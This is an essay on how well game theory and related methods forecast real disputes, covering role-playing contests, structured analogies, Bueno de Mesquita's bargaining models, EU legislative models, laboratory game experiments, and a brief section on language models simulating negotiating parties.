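Green defined game theory as "what game theorists do when faced with practical forecasting problems". This is a sensible definition for a manager deciding whom to consult, but it doesn't require anyone to write down a game, let alone solve one. He asked the game theorists how they had reached each forecast, and five economics students rated how far the answers applied game theory, giving an average of 2.2 out of 10. The scores may be low partly because the answers were brief, since Green had addressed the game theorists as experts and they had little reason to display their expertise. The raters also did not agree closely with each other. Of the 33 forecasts whose explanations showed the most knowledge of game theory, 48 per cent were correct, against 33 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

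In the 2005 paper Green concedes that there is no evidence that the game theorists built formal models, so the theory itself remains untested. He finds it unclear why they would not have built them if doing so would have helped. But these were unpaid volunteers who spent about 40 minutes on each dispute in the first contest, working from short descriptions that gave them no way to measure anyone's payoffs. It would have been odd if they had built models. The contests are decent evidence that a game theorist's opinion adds little to a point prediction of this kind, and very weak evidence about what a carefully built model could do. (Some forecasters do build and compute formal models of negotiations, and these have a separate record.)

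It is hard to tell which way the selection of game theorists biased the result. Armstrong thinks it favoured them. They were experienced volunteers who wanted their subject to do well and knew Green would publish their names, whereas many of the students just happened to be in class that day. But ten of those who refused did so because they thought the theory did not apply or because they lacked the information to build a model. They may be the people who would have insisted on a formal analysis.

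The evidence also came from a small group of researchers. Armstrong and his colleagues had collected the role-playing results for four of the original six disputes. With the permission of the journal's editor, he told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' substantive concerns. He then wrote one of the commentaries and became Green's co-author on the later studies. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and both men published their materials and asked sceptics to repeat the work. But in 2005 Green could find no comparable study by anyone else, and no independent team seems to have repeated the comparison since. That is a gap in the evidence, because the effect is large and cheap to test.

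### Experts, imagined roles and analogies

Knowing about conflicts in general seems to have helped hardly at all here. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) gave the same eight disputes to experts recruited through mailing lists for specialists in conflict management and forecasting. The experts' unaided judgement was right 32 per cent of the time, over 106 forecasts. The students, many of whom took part in a separate study by Green and Armstrong on the value of expertise, had been right 31 per cent of the time.

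In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong used nine disputes to test the common advice that negotiators should put themselves in the other side's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates to think through how each party would see the situation and then forecast the decision. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the undergraduates 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups that acted out the same disputes were right 60 per cent of the time.

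One method did improve on unaided judgement without any acting. Green and Armstrong call it structured analogies:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the dispute, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as they can think of.
4. The expert lists how each case resembles the dispute and differs from it, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and says which of the possible outcomes the case's own outcome best matches.
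5. The administrator derives the forecast by a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of whichever case the expert had rated most similar.

Forecasts made this way were right 46 per cent of the time. The table compares them with the other methods' results on the same eight disputes. The columns for experts and analogies come from Green and Armstrong, and the rest from Green's 2005 paper. "Simulated interaction" is Armstrong's term for role-playing in which the parties to a dispute deal with each other, so the term doesn't cover Panalba.

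| Dispute | Chance | Students, unaided | Experts, unaided | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' Protest | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| 55% Pay Plan | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Distribution Channel | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Zenith Investment | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
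| Personal grievance | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Euphrates dispute | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' dispute | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| **Average** | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

Experts who thought of at least two analogies without help, and who had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60 per cent of the time. That is nearly as accurate as simulated interaction, but these experts made only a fraction of the 97 analogy forecasts. Discussing the problem with others did not help.

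The comparison with unaided experts is weaker than a randomized experiment would be. Green and Armstrong sent the more demanding analogy questionnaire to more people because fewer returned it. They also counted a forecast as unaided if the expert given that questionnaire could think of no analogy, as was the case for 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts. This could have made the analogy method look better than it is by moving less knowledgeable experts into the unaided group. It probably didn't, because those 44 forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other 62.

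### When an analogy misleads

Analogies can help because they make forecasters look at what happened to other people. Green and Armstrong repeat a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a small team designing a school curriculum in Israel. The team members estimated that they would need between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked a member with long experience of such projects to think of similar teams. The man said that about 40 per cent of them had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years, but he had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The project took eight years.

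A single analogy can also give false confidence. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, it relied only on a comparison with the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which it considered the most similar site. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated for long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

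The structured procedure guards against this by having experts list several cases and note the differences as well as the similarities. But Green and Armstrong took the forecast from the case rated most similar, which can still be the wrong one. In the telephone takeover, 11 of the 12 analogy forecasts were wrong, which is worse than guessing. Other hostile bids may have been a bad guide to a contest that ended in the sale of one division. In the nurses' dispute, unaided experts were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those who used analogies. The method did best on the Euphrates dispute, where 11 of 12 forecasts were correct.

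### Why acting a dispute out might work

Armstrong expects a forecasting method to be more accurate the more realistically it represents the conflict. This explanation fits the results but leaves open which part of the realism matters.

One possible explanation for the accuracy of role-playing is the interaction between players. In a simulation, one side makes an offer, the other takes offence or sees an opening, and the next offer depends on that reaction. A person thinking alone has to imagine every step, and an error at any of them can change the predicted outcome. The failure of role thinking supports this explanation, because the people in that study considered the same roles and lacked only the other players.

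It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the role-players in Panalba were all directors of one company with no opponent in the room, and they still scored 76 per cent against 34 per cent for unaided judges. Something about occupying a role, or deciding as a group, must have changed their judgement. Green describes an experiment that suggests how. Linda Babcock and colleagues gave people identical material about a legal dispute and asked what a fair judgement would be. Those told beforehand that they would be the complainant's lawyer gave different answers from those told they would act for the defendant, because each group read the evidence in its own favour. Real disputants presumably do the same. Role-players may reproduce this bias, while a neutral analyst has to remember to allow for it.

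Green also has an anecdote about how hard it is to believe role-play results. In the late 1990s the New Zealand company Contact Energy had its executives play rival electricity generators to see how a newly split market would behave. The executives ignored the result because their behaviour in the roles was so far from what they thought companies would and should do. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

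Wright suggested instead that everyone has some experience of conflict but sees its relevance only once they are caught up in a simulation. He proposed stopping role-plays shortly before the end and asking the players to predict the result, which would show whether taking part improves a person's own forecasts.

Hindsight may also have helped the role-players. For six of the eight disputes, the researchers listed the possible decisions after they knew the outcome, and the descriptions may contain unintended hints that people pick up when they act them out. In the other two, role-players scored 60 per cent on the football dispute and 82 per cent on the nurses' dispute, compared with 29 and 50 per cent for the game theorists. Hindsight in the lists therefore can't explain the whole advantage, although two disputes are a small sample.

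Simulations can also be useful when their most common result is wrong. Armstrong and a colleague studied a negotiation over journal royalties between the publisher John Wiley and the International Institute of Forecasters. Unaided judges put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12 per cent. It was cancelled in 42 per cent of the role-plays, and the real contract was cancelled too. Someone relying on the role-plays would still have expected an agreement, but would have had good reason to prepare for losing the contract.

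### Language models in the roles

Recruiting and briefing six or ten people for each simulation takes work, but AI language models could play the same parts hundreds of times overnight. To repeat Green's contest with models, researchers would have them act out real disputes, then compare their decisions with what happened and with the forecast the same model makes from only reading the description. Research from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of this test.

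The most encouraging result is in predicting court judgments. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes a system by Jiang and Yang that consistently improved these predictions by having several model-based agents, each with its own role, reason about a case separately and then discuss it until they agreed. But judges deliberating on a case are trying to reach a shared answer, unlike a union and an employer, who want different things.

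Other researchers have simulated the opposing parties and mostly checked whether the process looks realistic. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), legal experts reconstructed the mediation of 20 real disputes, and models generated their own versions from the same case descriptions. On most criteria, evaluators could not tell the simulated mediations from the real ones. This is little evidence that the models can forecast outcomes, because a convincing mediation can still end in the wrong settlement. *LLM Agents in Law* reports that simulations with this system showed group polarisation and "surface consensus", which may also occur in real mediation or may be produced by the models.

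*DEBATE* (2025) compared role-playing models with 2,792 people in group debates and found that the models' opinions converged too early. Training the models on human conversations improved surface features such as wording. Premature agreement would be a serious fault in simulating a dispute, because the simulation would forecast settlements where real parties hold out, as the football players did for most of a season.

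The result can also depend on the scenario the researcher writes. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), models play the judge, plaintiff and defendant in Chinese civil cases. Adding organisational pressure shifted the simulated judge's attention towards efficiency, and adding social pressure shifted it towards what outsiders would accept. Real judges may well respond the same way. A forecaster therefore also has to work out how much pressure to write into the prompt.

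*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with students. Both played the same geopolitical simulations, including one on the US–China trade war and one on the US–EU dispute over Greenland, and chose an economic, a security and a political action for each actor. Students were the successful forecasters in Green's studies, so a model that behaved just as they do might share some of their accuracy, although agreement with students is only a proxy for agreement with governments.

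Prompting a single model to predict the combined result of several actors' choices has worked less well. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), the better of two prompted models, GPT-6-Sol, predicted the exact result of a turn in the board game Diplomacy 40.5 per cent of the time, even when given every player's orders. Assuming that every order succeeded as written was right 51.1 per cent of the time. On data from the prediction market Polymarket, the model scored 54.6 per cent and a standard statistical method scored 68.8. Much smaller models trained on such data beat the prompted ones, scoring 65.1 per cent in Diplomacy and 66.1 on Polymarket. Diplomacy's rules determine most of the result once the orders are known, so the Diplomacy test measures the ability to apply rules more than the ability to understand people.

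Green could exclude anyone who recognised a case, but a model tested on his original disputes may have read his papers, the news reports behind them and the outcomes during training. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that models told to pretend they don't know an outcome don't reliably reason as if they didn't. The study instead follows a conflict that began after all the models it tested had been trained. Unresolved disputes would suit a new contest because neither the models nor whoever wrote the list of possible decisions would know the outcome.

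## The record of formal models built to forecast negotiations

The game theorists in Green's contest do not seem to have built models, but Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has been building them since the early 1980s. In 1984 he published a forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would hold power in Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, with Khamenei slightly ahead. Five years later Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. Anyone who makes enough forecasts will have some successes like this, so the model's overall accuracy matters more, as does whether a simpler method would do as well.

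### How the program turns expert estimates into a forecast

Bueno de Mesquita's original program works only on disputes whose possible outcomes fit on a single scale. One of his published examples is the European Community's argument over how many years to delay emission standards for medium-sized cars. Experts supply three numbers for each party: its position, its power (how far it could sway the others if everyone tried their hardest) and its salience (how much priority it gives the issue). Germany wanted a delay of 4 years, with a power of 0.16 and a salience of 80 out of 100. Britain wanted 10 years, with the same power and a salience of 90. Ireland wanted 7 years, with a power of 0.05 and a salience of only 10.

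The program then works in rounds. These steps follow the reconstruction by Scholz, Calbert and Smith in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011):

1. Give each party a weight equal to its power times its salience, and find the weighted median, the position with no more than half the total weight on either side.
2. For each pair of parties, A and B, estimate A's chance of winning if it challenges B to adopt its position. This depends on the weight of everyone who prefers A's position to B's, and on how strongly they prefer it.
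3. Compare what A expects from a challenge with what it expects from leaving B alone, in which case B may stay put or drift towards the median.
4. Do the same from B's side. If both expect to gain from a challenge, they clash. If only A does, B moves part or all of the way towards A. If neither does, nothing happens.
5. Let each party accept one of the offers it has received, favouring those the proposer can best enforce and, among equals, the one that requires the smallest move. Then start again from the new positions.

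The forecast is the median position when the rounds stop. In step 3, the value to A of a challenge is

s[PW + (1 − P)L] + (1 − s)W,

where s is B's salience, which serves as the chance that B resists, P is A's chance of winning if B does, and W and L are what winning and losing are worth to A. In the car dispute, the countries that wanted 4 years had a combined weight of 24.8 and those that wanted 10 had 33.6. The countries at 7 years were equally far from both, so Germany's chance of prevailing over Britain was 24.8/58.4, or 42 per cent.

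Two parties can both expect to gain from the same clash, so their expectations need not be consistent with each other, as they would be in a Nash equilibrium. Even an excellent forecasting record for this program would support equilibrium analysis only indirectly.

Bueno de Mesquita first used such calculations to predict wars by estimating whether a state would gain from challenging a rival. Fearon's bargaining model, by contrast, is meant to explain why the two sides don't settle. The early versions of Bueno de Mesquita's calculations added up what every third country might contribute, so the possible scores for a pair of states grew with the number of countries. This made scores from different years hard to compare. Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman called this a serious shortcoming in 1986 and changed the formula.

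### What the 90 per cent figure measured

The CIA tested the model's forecasts against those of its own analysts. Stanley Feder, a former high-level CIA analyst, told the Hoover Institution that the test covered "scores of issues", that the forecasts were made before the events, and that the model was accurate 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, cites the same figure for more than 1,700 cases but concedes that most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

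Green objected that, according to Feder's own 1995 evaluation, the government analysts who supplied the inputs were also right about 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the rest of the comparison. The model and the analysts both pointed in the right direction 90 per cent of the time, but the model hit what Feder called the bull's eye in about 60 per cent of cases, twice as often as the analysts, and it was right when the two disagreed.

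The model hit the bull's eye 60 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for the analysts. That is much better evidence for the model than the famous 90 per cent figure, which the analysts could match without it. But the result depends on how close a forecast had to be to count as a bull's eye. The analysts also had to combine many parties' positions, power and salience in their heads. Any consistent arithmetic applied to the same numbers might have beaten them, and the reported comparison did not include a simpler formula.

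### Rebuilding the program

Outsiders can't run the original program because Bueno de Mesquita's former firm owns the code. He has said that his books and papers describe the mathematics well enough for anyone to build something close. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, found errors and gaps in those descriptions and had to combine formulas from several publications to reconstruct the model.

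Their version reproduced the published charts of what Belgium and France expected from their dealings with other countries, at least in showing who expected to gain and who expected to lose. The published chart for the Netherlands instead matched their results for Luxembourg, so they concluded that it was mislabelled or otherwise wrong. On a second example, from a 1997 paper, their results differed wildly from the published ones.

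They also found that the program was sensitive to the arbitrary value set for the chance that a rival left alone will stay where it is. Bueno de Mesquita's papers variously set this at 1 and at 0.5. Switching between the two changed the kind of encounter the program predicted between the Netherlands and both Greece and Belgium. The forecast also depended on when the program stopped, because the median began at 8.4 years, rose to 9.9 for four rounds, fell to 7.4 and climbed back to 9.6. Bueno de Mesquita's published forecast was 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the countries were willing to negotiate for longer. The actual delay was 8.83 years.

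Medians can be unstable even before any bargaining starts. In the original inputs, the countries that wanted 7 years or less had a total weight of 34.1, and those that wanted 10 had 33.6, so the weighted median was 7. Raising Britain's salience from 90 to 94, a difference no expert could reliably detect, would move the median to 10. The weighted average of the same positions would rise only from 7.39 to 7.41.

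The average still did worse here than either of Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts, missing by more than 1.4 years. But he chose this example to illustrate his method. A fair comparison would test every model on many disputes, using the same inputs.

### Rival models on the same European decisions

*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König, compared the predictions of formal models with actual outcomes on 162 disputed issues in 66 proposals for EU laws. On each issue, experts placed the positions of the 15 member states, the European Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated how much each cared about the issue. The researchers based their estimates of each participant's power mainly on formal voting weights. Their simplest error measure was the distance between the predicted and actual outcomes,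 averaged over the issues.

In the book's concluding chapter, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, in *Evidence with insight*, describe the competing models. The procedural models treat law-making as a non-cooperative game set by the formal rules, such as who may propose a law and who can block it, and take a Nash equilibrium of that game as the forecast. The bargaining models assume that the parties settle most of the matter informally before anyone votes. Bueno de Mesquita's program was among them. So was the compromise model, which is only a weighted average:

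forecast = sum of (power × salience × position) / sum of (power × salience).

Suppose three governments disagree about what percentage of a cigarette packet a health warning should cover.

| Government | Power | Salience | Position | Power × salience | Power × salience × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 20 | 600 | 12,000 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 80 | 300 | 24,000 |
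| **Total** | | | | 1,000 | 41,000 |

The forecast is 41,000/1,000, or 41 per cent of the packet. A plain average of the positions is 50. A has more than half the weight, so the weighted median is A's position, 20, whatever the others want. If the governments settle on 45, the forecast is off by 4 points, the average by 5 and the median by 25.

The weighted average has a basis in game theory. Achen showed that it approximates the Nash bargaining solution, which is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement, and is different from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that each party suffers a large loss D if negotiations fail, and that an agreement at p gives party i a loss equal to its salience times the squared distance from its position, sᵢ(p − xᵢ)². Its gain from agreeing is then D − sᵢ(p − xᵢ)². If each gain has an exponent equal to that party's power,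 wᵢ, the logarithm of the product is the sum of wᵢ log(D − sᵢ(p − xᵢ)²). When D is large, maximising that sum is nearly the same as minimising the sum of wᵢsᵢ(p − xᵢ)², which the weighted average does.

The compromise model predicted best and the procedural models worst. Models that mixed bargaining with procedure did worse the more procedure they contained. Bueno de Mesquita's program did only slightly better than the procedural models. In a smaller test in 1994, it had matched or slightly beaten the compromise model, but Schneider and colleagues attributed that result to luck.

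Even the winner, the compromise model, was not very accurate. According to Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, it typically missed by 17 to 27 points on a scale of 0 to 100, depending on the legislative procedure. If outcomes were spread evenly along the scale, someone who guessed 50 every time would miss by 25 on average. Golub also notes Achen's finding that a plain average that ignored power and salience was just as accurate.

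Schneider and colleagues think the procedural models failed mainly because they treated each law as an isolated contest. EU governments prefer unanimous agreement even when a majority could outvote the rest, and a government that gives way on an issue it cares little about can expect the favour back later. This counts against the models' use of one-off games more than against equilibrium itself. But a repeated game has many equilibria, so an analyst who switched to one would need a reason to pick the equilibrium near the average.

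### A new program and newer data

Bueno de Mesquita raised his own objection to the comparison in *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* (2004), where he asked whether the EU issues belonged to a repeated game or a single one. He designed his programs for disputes where the parties can coerce each other, whereas EU lawmaking is mostly cooperative.

In 2011 he tested a replacement that is much closer to an equilibrium model. Each pair of parties plays a game of proposals, counter-proposals and threats. Neither knows whether the other would rather coerce than compromise, or whether it would fight back if coerced. The program searches for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is best given its beliefs, and the parties update those beliefs by Bayes' rule as they see what the others do. It also uses rules of thumb to set costs and decide when the talks end. The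 forecast is a weighted average of the proposals the program counts as credible.

These are the errors Bueno de Mesquita reports for the 162 issues, with every party given equal power:

| Method | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| New program | 12.7 | 22.8 |
| Old program | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Weighted median of starting positions | 20.0 | 28.2 |
| Weighted average of starting positions | 14.4 | 22.5 |

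The new program was much better than the old one but only about as accurate as the average. Bueno de Mesquita expected it to do better on the 37 issues where the EU had no existing policy to fall back on, because bargaining there should be harder. Its mean error on those issues was 16.9 points, compared with 19.4 for the average. On the 111 issues that were new business rather than amendments, the errors were nearly equal, at 23.4 for the program and 23.8 for the average. He gives some evidence that the program adds information on such issues, but the gain in accuracy is small.

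A simpler approach, the Nash bargaining solution, did better on the full set. *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) compared versions of it on the same proposals. The best version took account of salience and had a mean error of 19.5 points. Versions that gave stronger parties more influence were less accurate on average, though their forecasts were exact relatively often.

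Procedural models have done better on some later decisions. Their forecasts depend on what the analyst assumes will happen if talks fail, and this is easy to get wrong. On 35 disputed issues in the reforms of EU economic governance between 1997 and 2013, a procedural model that took the existing rule as the fallback missed by 31 points on average. A version that assumed failure would be extremely damaging missed by 20, close to the compromise model's 18. This second version was nearer the actual outcome on 18 of the issues, while the compromise model was nearer on 11. The assumption is reasonable for these reforms, since governments negotiated some of them during the euro crisis, but an analyst would have to make it before knowing the result.

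Errors in the expert data could also put procedural models at a disadvantage, because misplacing one pivotal government can change the whole forecast but has less effect on an average. Jonathan Slapin argued that such errors might lead researchers to choose the wrong model as best. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) replied in *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error*, using simulated data. They found that if real decisions followed the procedural model, it would have predicted best even with large data errors. They still advise against discarding procedural models.

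### Separating the equilibrium from the inputs

Most of the accuracy in the EU tests seems to come from knowing what each party wants. A plain average of the parties' positions uses only that information, and no model has beaten it by much across the whole set of issues. Knowing how much each party cares about an issue (its salience) may help a little.

Power is harder to measure and seems to improve forecasts less. When researchers asked 15 practitioners to rate each member state's power from 0 to 100, the answers ranged from 0 to 95 for Luxembourg and from 0 to 80 for Austria. Golub used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the power scores that made the compromise model most accurate. For laws that needed a qualified majority of governments and the Parliament's consent, the best scores cut the average error from 27.3 to 19.4 points. In those scores, Sweden had the most power, and Germany,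 France, Italy and Britain had none. Because Golub fitted the scores to known outcomes, the error would probably be larger on new laws.

The best evidence that equilibrium calculations improve forecasts comes from nine further EU issues. For these, Bueno de Mesquita had expert estimates of a fourth input, resolve, which is how much a party prefers holding firm to reaching a deal. His new program's mean error was 8.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the weighted average and 21.5 for the old program. When he gave every party the same middling resolve, the new program's error rose to 22.2, nearly twice that of the weighted average. The equilibrium calculation therefore beat the average only when it had the resolve estimates. He did not test whether a simple formula could have used those estimates just as well, and nine issues are too few to settle the question.

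Equilibrium models may still do better in the coercive disputes they were designed for, which the EU data can't test. The data also can't show whether a model would predict a breakdown, because the researchers included only proposals that reached a final decision. A forecaster facing a possible strike or war needs to know whether the parties will settle at all, and averaging their positions assumes that they will.

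## What laboratory games and bargaining experiments show

A wrong forecast of an EU law may mean that the model was bad, or only that an expert misjudged how much Austria cared. Experiments remove most of that doubt because the experimenter writes the rules, explains them to everyone and pays people according to their choices. An analyst therefore knows who the players are, what they can do and what each result earns them, but still has to guess what they care about besides money.

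### Same equilibrium, different behaviour

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had students play ten games once each for cash. In all ten, most students played roughly as equilibrium predicts. Goeree and Holt then changed the payoffs in each game, often without changing the equilibrium, and the predictions failed.

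One of the ten was the traveller's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu devised in 1994. An airline has lost two travellers' identical souvenirs and asks each traveller separately what theirs was worth. In Goeree and Holt's version, claims could range from 180 to 300 cents. Each traveller receives the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets a bonus of R and the higher claimant pays a penalty of R.

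Suppose R is 5 cents and both players plan to claim 300. Either could claim 299 instead and receive 299 + 5 = 304. Expecting that, the other does better by claiming 298, which pays 303. From any pair of equal claims above 180, a player who cuts their claim by a cent loses 1 cent and gains R. Unequal claims are also unstable, because the higher claimant would gain by undercutting the other, or by matching a claim of 180. For any R above 1 cent, the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180.

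When the penalty, R, was 180, close to 80 per cent of the students claimed the minimum of 180, and the average claim was 201. When R was 5, about the same share claimed the maximum of 300, and the average was 280. Practice does not seem to remove the effect. In an earlier experiment by Monica Capra, Goeree and colleagues, people played repeatedly, and claims stayed near the maximum when the penalty was very small but fell to the minimum when it was large.

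The students' behaviour makes sense given what each mistake costs. With R at 5, someone who claims 300 against a claim of 180 gets 175, only 5 cents less than the best possible reply. Someone who claims 180 against a claim of 300 gets 185 and could have had 304. Equilibrium depends on whether a player could gain by changing their choice, not on how much, so R should have made no difference. The direction-of-change prediction therefore failed as well as the point prediction.

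Another pair of games used a version of matching pennies. The row player gets 80 cents at top left or bottom right and 40 otherwise, and the column player gets whichever of the two amounts the row player doesn't. Goeree and Holt then changed only the row player's payoff at top left. The table gives the percentage of players who chose each option.

| Row player's payoff at top left | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
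|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 48 |
| 320 | 50 | 96 | 12.5 | 16 |
| 44 | 50 | 8 | 91 | 80 |

In equilibrium, the row player's probabilities have to keep the column player indifferent. The column player's payoffs never changed, so the row players should have kept choosing top half the time. Instead, they favored the row that offered more money. The column players expected this and played fairly close to their equilibrium frequencies.

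Goeree and Holt also tested the reasoning about empty threats that produced a low pay rise in the nurses' dispute. The first player could end the game with a safe payoff or pass the move to a second player, who could then take 50 cents or punish the first player. The subgame-perfect equilibrium is the same whether punishing costs the second player 40 cents or 2 cents, but nobody punished at 40 cents, and almost half of those who had the chance did at 2 cents.

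Goeree and Holt chose the changes to make equilibrium predictions fail, so these examples can't show how often that happens. They do show that an equilibrium prediction can be wrong even when the model has the correct rules and monetary payoffs.

### How many steps people reason

The guessing game shows how many steps of reasoning people take before they stop. Each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to the target, two thirds of the average, wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7 and there is no point guessing higher. If everyone sees that, the target can't exceed 44.4. If everyone sees that too, it can't exceed 29.6, and the argument continues until the only guess left is 0.

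When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game for *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), the average first guess was about 37, and many guesses clustered near 33 and 22. Level-k models explain the clusters. A level-0 player picks at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level-0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level-1 and guesses 22. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, each player assumes that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels and guesses accordingly.

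*Experiments on Cognition, Communication, Coordination, and Cooperation in Relationships* (Crawford, 2018) reviews how people play such games the first time. They avoid dominated strategies more than 90 per cent of the time but are much less willing to rely on others to do the same. Most first guesses in the guessing game are consistent with zero to three rounds of eliminating dominated strategies, while reaching equilibrium in the traveller's dilemma takes about 120 rounds.

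Level-1 reasoning also predicts the change in the traveller's dilemma. Suppose the other traveller's claim is equally likely to be any of the 121 amounts. Raising your own claim from x to x + 1 then changes your expected payoff by

(300 − x − 2R)/121.

With R at 5, this is positive until x reaches 290, so a level-1 player claims about 290. With R at 180, it is always negative, so the player claims 180. In the experiment, the average claim was 280 with R at 5 and 201 with R at 180.

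Anyone who guesses 0 in the first round of the guessing game will almost certainly lose. When the *Financial Times* ran the game as a reader competition in 1997, the winning guess was 13. People who play repeatedly move towards 0, though Nagel's groups had not reached it after four rounds. Crawford distinguishes reaching equilibrium by learning from reaching it by thinking. The experiments support the learning explanation in many settings, but most people cannot reach equilibrium by thinking alone unless the game is very simple.

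### Errors that depend on their cost

Quantal response models start from the idea that people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, give the standard formula. The probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(λ × expected payoff of a) / (the sum of the same expression over all options).

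If λ is 0, people choose at random. As λ grows, they become more likely to choose the best option. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone chooses this way and expects everyone else to do the same.

In the matching pennies game with the 320-cent payoff, suppose that λ is 0.05 when payoffs are measured in cents, and that column players choose left 22% of the time.

- Top is then worth 0.22 × 320 + 0.78 × 40 = 101.6 cents, and bottom is worth 0.22 × 40 + 0.78 × 80 = 71.2.
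- The difference is 30.4, and exp(0.05 × 30.4) is about 4.6. Row players are therefore 4.6 times as likely to choose top as bottom, which means they choose top 82 per cent of the time.
- Against that, left is worth 47.2 cents to a column player and right is worth 72.8. Column players choose left 22 per cent of the time, as assumed.

In this equilibrium, therefore, row players choose top 82 per cent of the time and column players choose left 22 per cent of the time. The figures were 96 and 16 per cent in the experiment, and are 50 and 12.5 per cent in the Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium therefore predicts the row players' choices much better than the Nash equilibrium does, and the column players' choices slightly worse. But if row players care only about expected money, no value of λ makes them choose top more than about 85 per cent of the time, so something else was drawing them to top.

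The model also predicts that people will make fewer errors when more money is involved, because multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. Multiplying the payoffs does not change a Nash equilibrium.

Crawford has two objections to quantal response equilibrium. Its predictions depend heavily on the assumed distribution of errors, which is chosen mostly by convention. It is also even harder for a player to work out by reasoning than a Nash equilibrium. The second objection matters less to a forecaster, who only needs the formula to match what people do.

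### Where equilibrium predicts well

In a market-entry game, each player can stay out for a fixed payment or enter a market with a limited capacity. Entrants earn more than the fixed payment if the market has room for them all, and less if it is overcrowded. In equilibrium, the number of entrants is close to the capacity. The same happens in experiments, often within a few rounds and without any discussion. Daniel Kahneman, who ran an early version, wrote that to a psychologist "it looks like magic".

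The equilibrium predicts the total number of entrants well, but individuals' patterns of entering and staying out don't resemble it. Its accuracy also depends on what entrants think they are competing on. When Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo based entrants' earnings on their rank in a test of skill or knowledge, too many people entered, apparently because they overrated themselves, and entrants as a group often lost money.

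In a double auction, buyers and sellers both call out prices. Vernon Smith began running these auctions with students in the 1950s, giving each buyer a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. Prices usually settled near the level where supply equals demand, even though there were few traders and none knew enough to calculate that level. This is a market equilibrium, which is related to a Nash equilibrium but distinct from it. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder later replaced the people with computer programs that bid at random but never at a loss. These markets still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, which means that much of the success must come from the rules of the auction.

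Professional sport offers a test with experienced players and large rewards. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta's *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003) studied 1,417 football penalties. Each kicker has a natural side, which is their own left if they are right-footed. The table shows the percentage of penalties scored.

| | Keeper dives to the kicker's natural side | Keeper dives to the other side |
|---|---|---|
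| **Kicker shoots to natural side** | 69.9 | 92.9 |
| **Kicker shoots to other side** | 95.0 | 58.3 |

Let k be the probability that the kicker shoots to the natural side. The keeper is indifferent when

69.9k + 95.0(1 − k) = 92.9k + 58.3(1 − k),

so k is 61.5 per cent. The kickers' actual figure was 60.0. The same calculation for the keepers gives 58.0 per cent, and the actual figure was 57.7.

Professional athletes don't always play as equilibrium predicts. Mark Walker and John Wooders found that top tennis players won about equally often whichever side they served to, as equilibrium requires, but switched sides too often for their serves to be random. Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt found that baseball pitchers threw too many fastballs and American football teams passed too rarely. Both also switched too often from one type of pitch or play to another.

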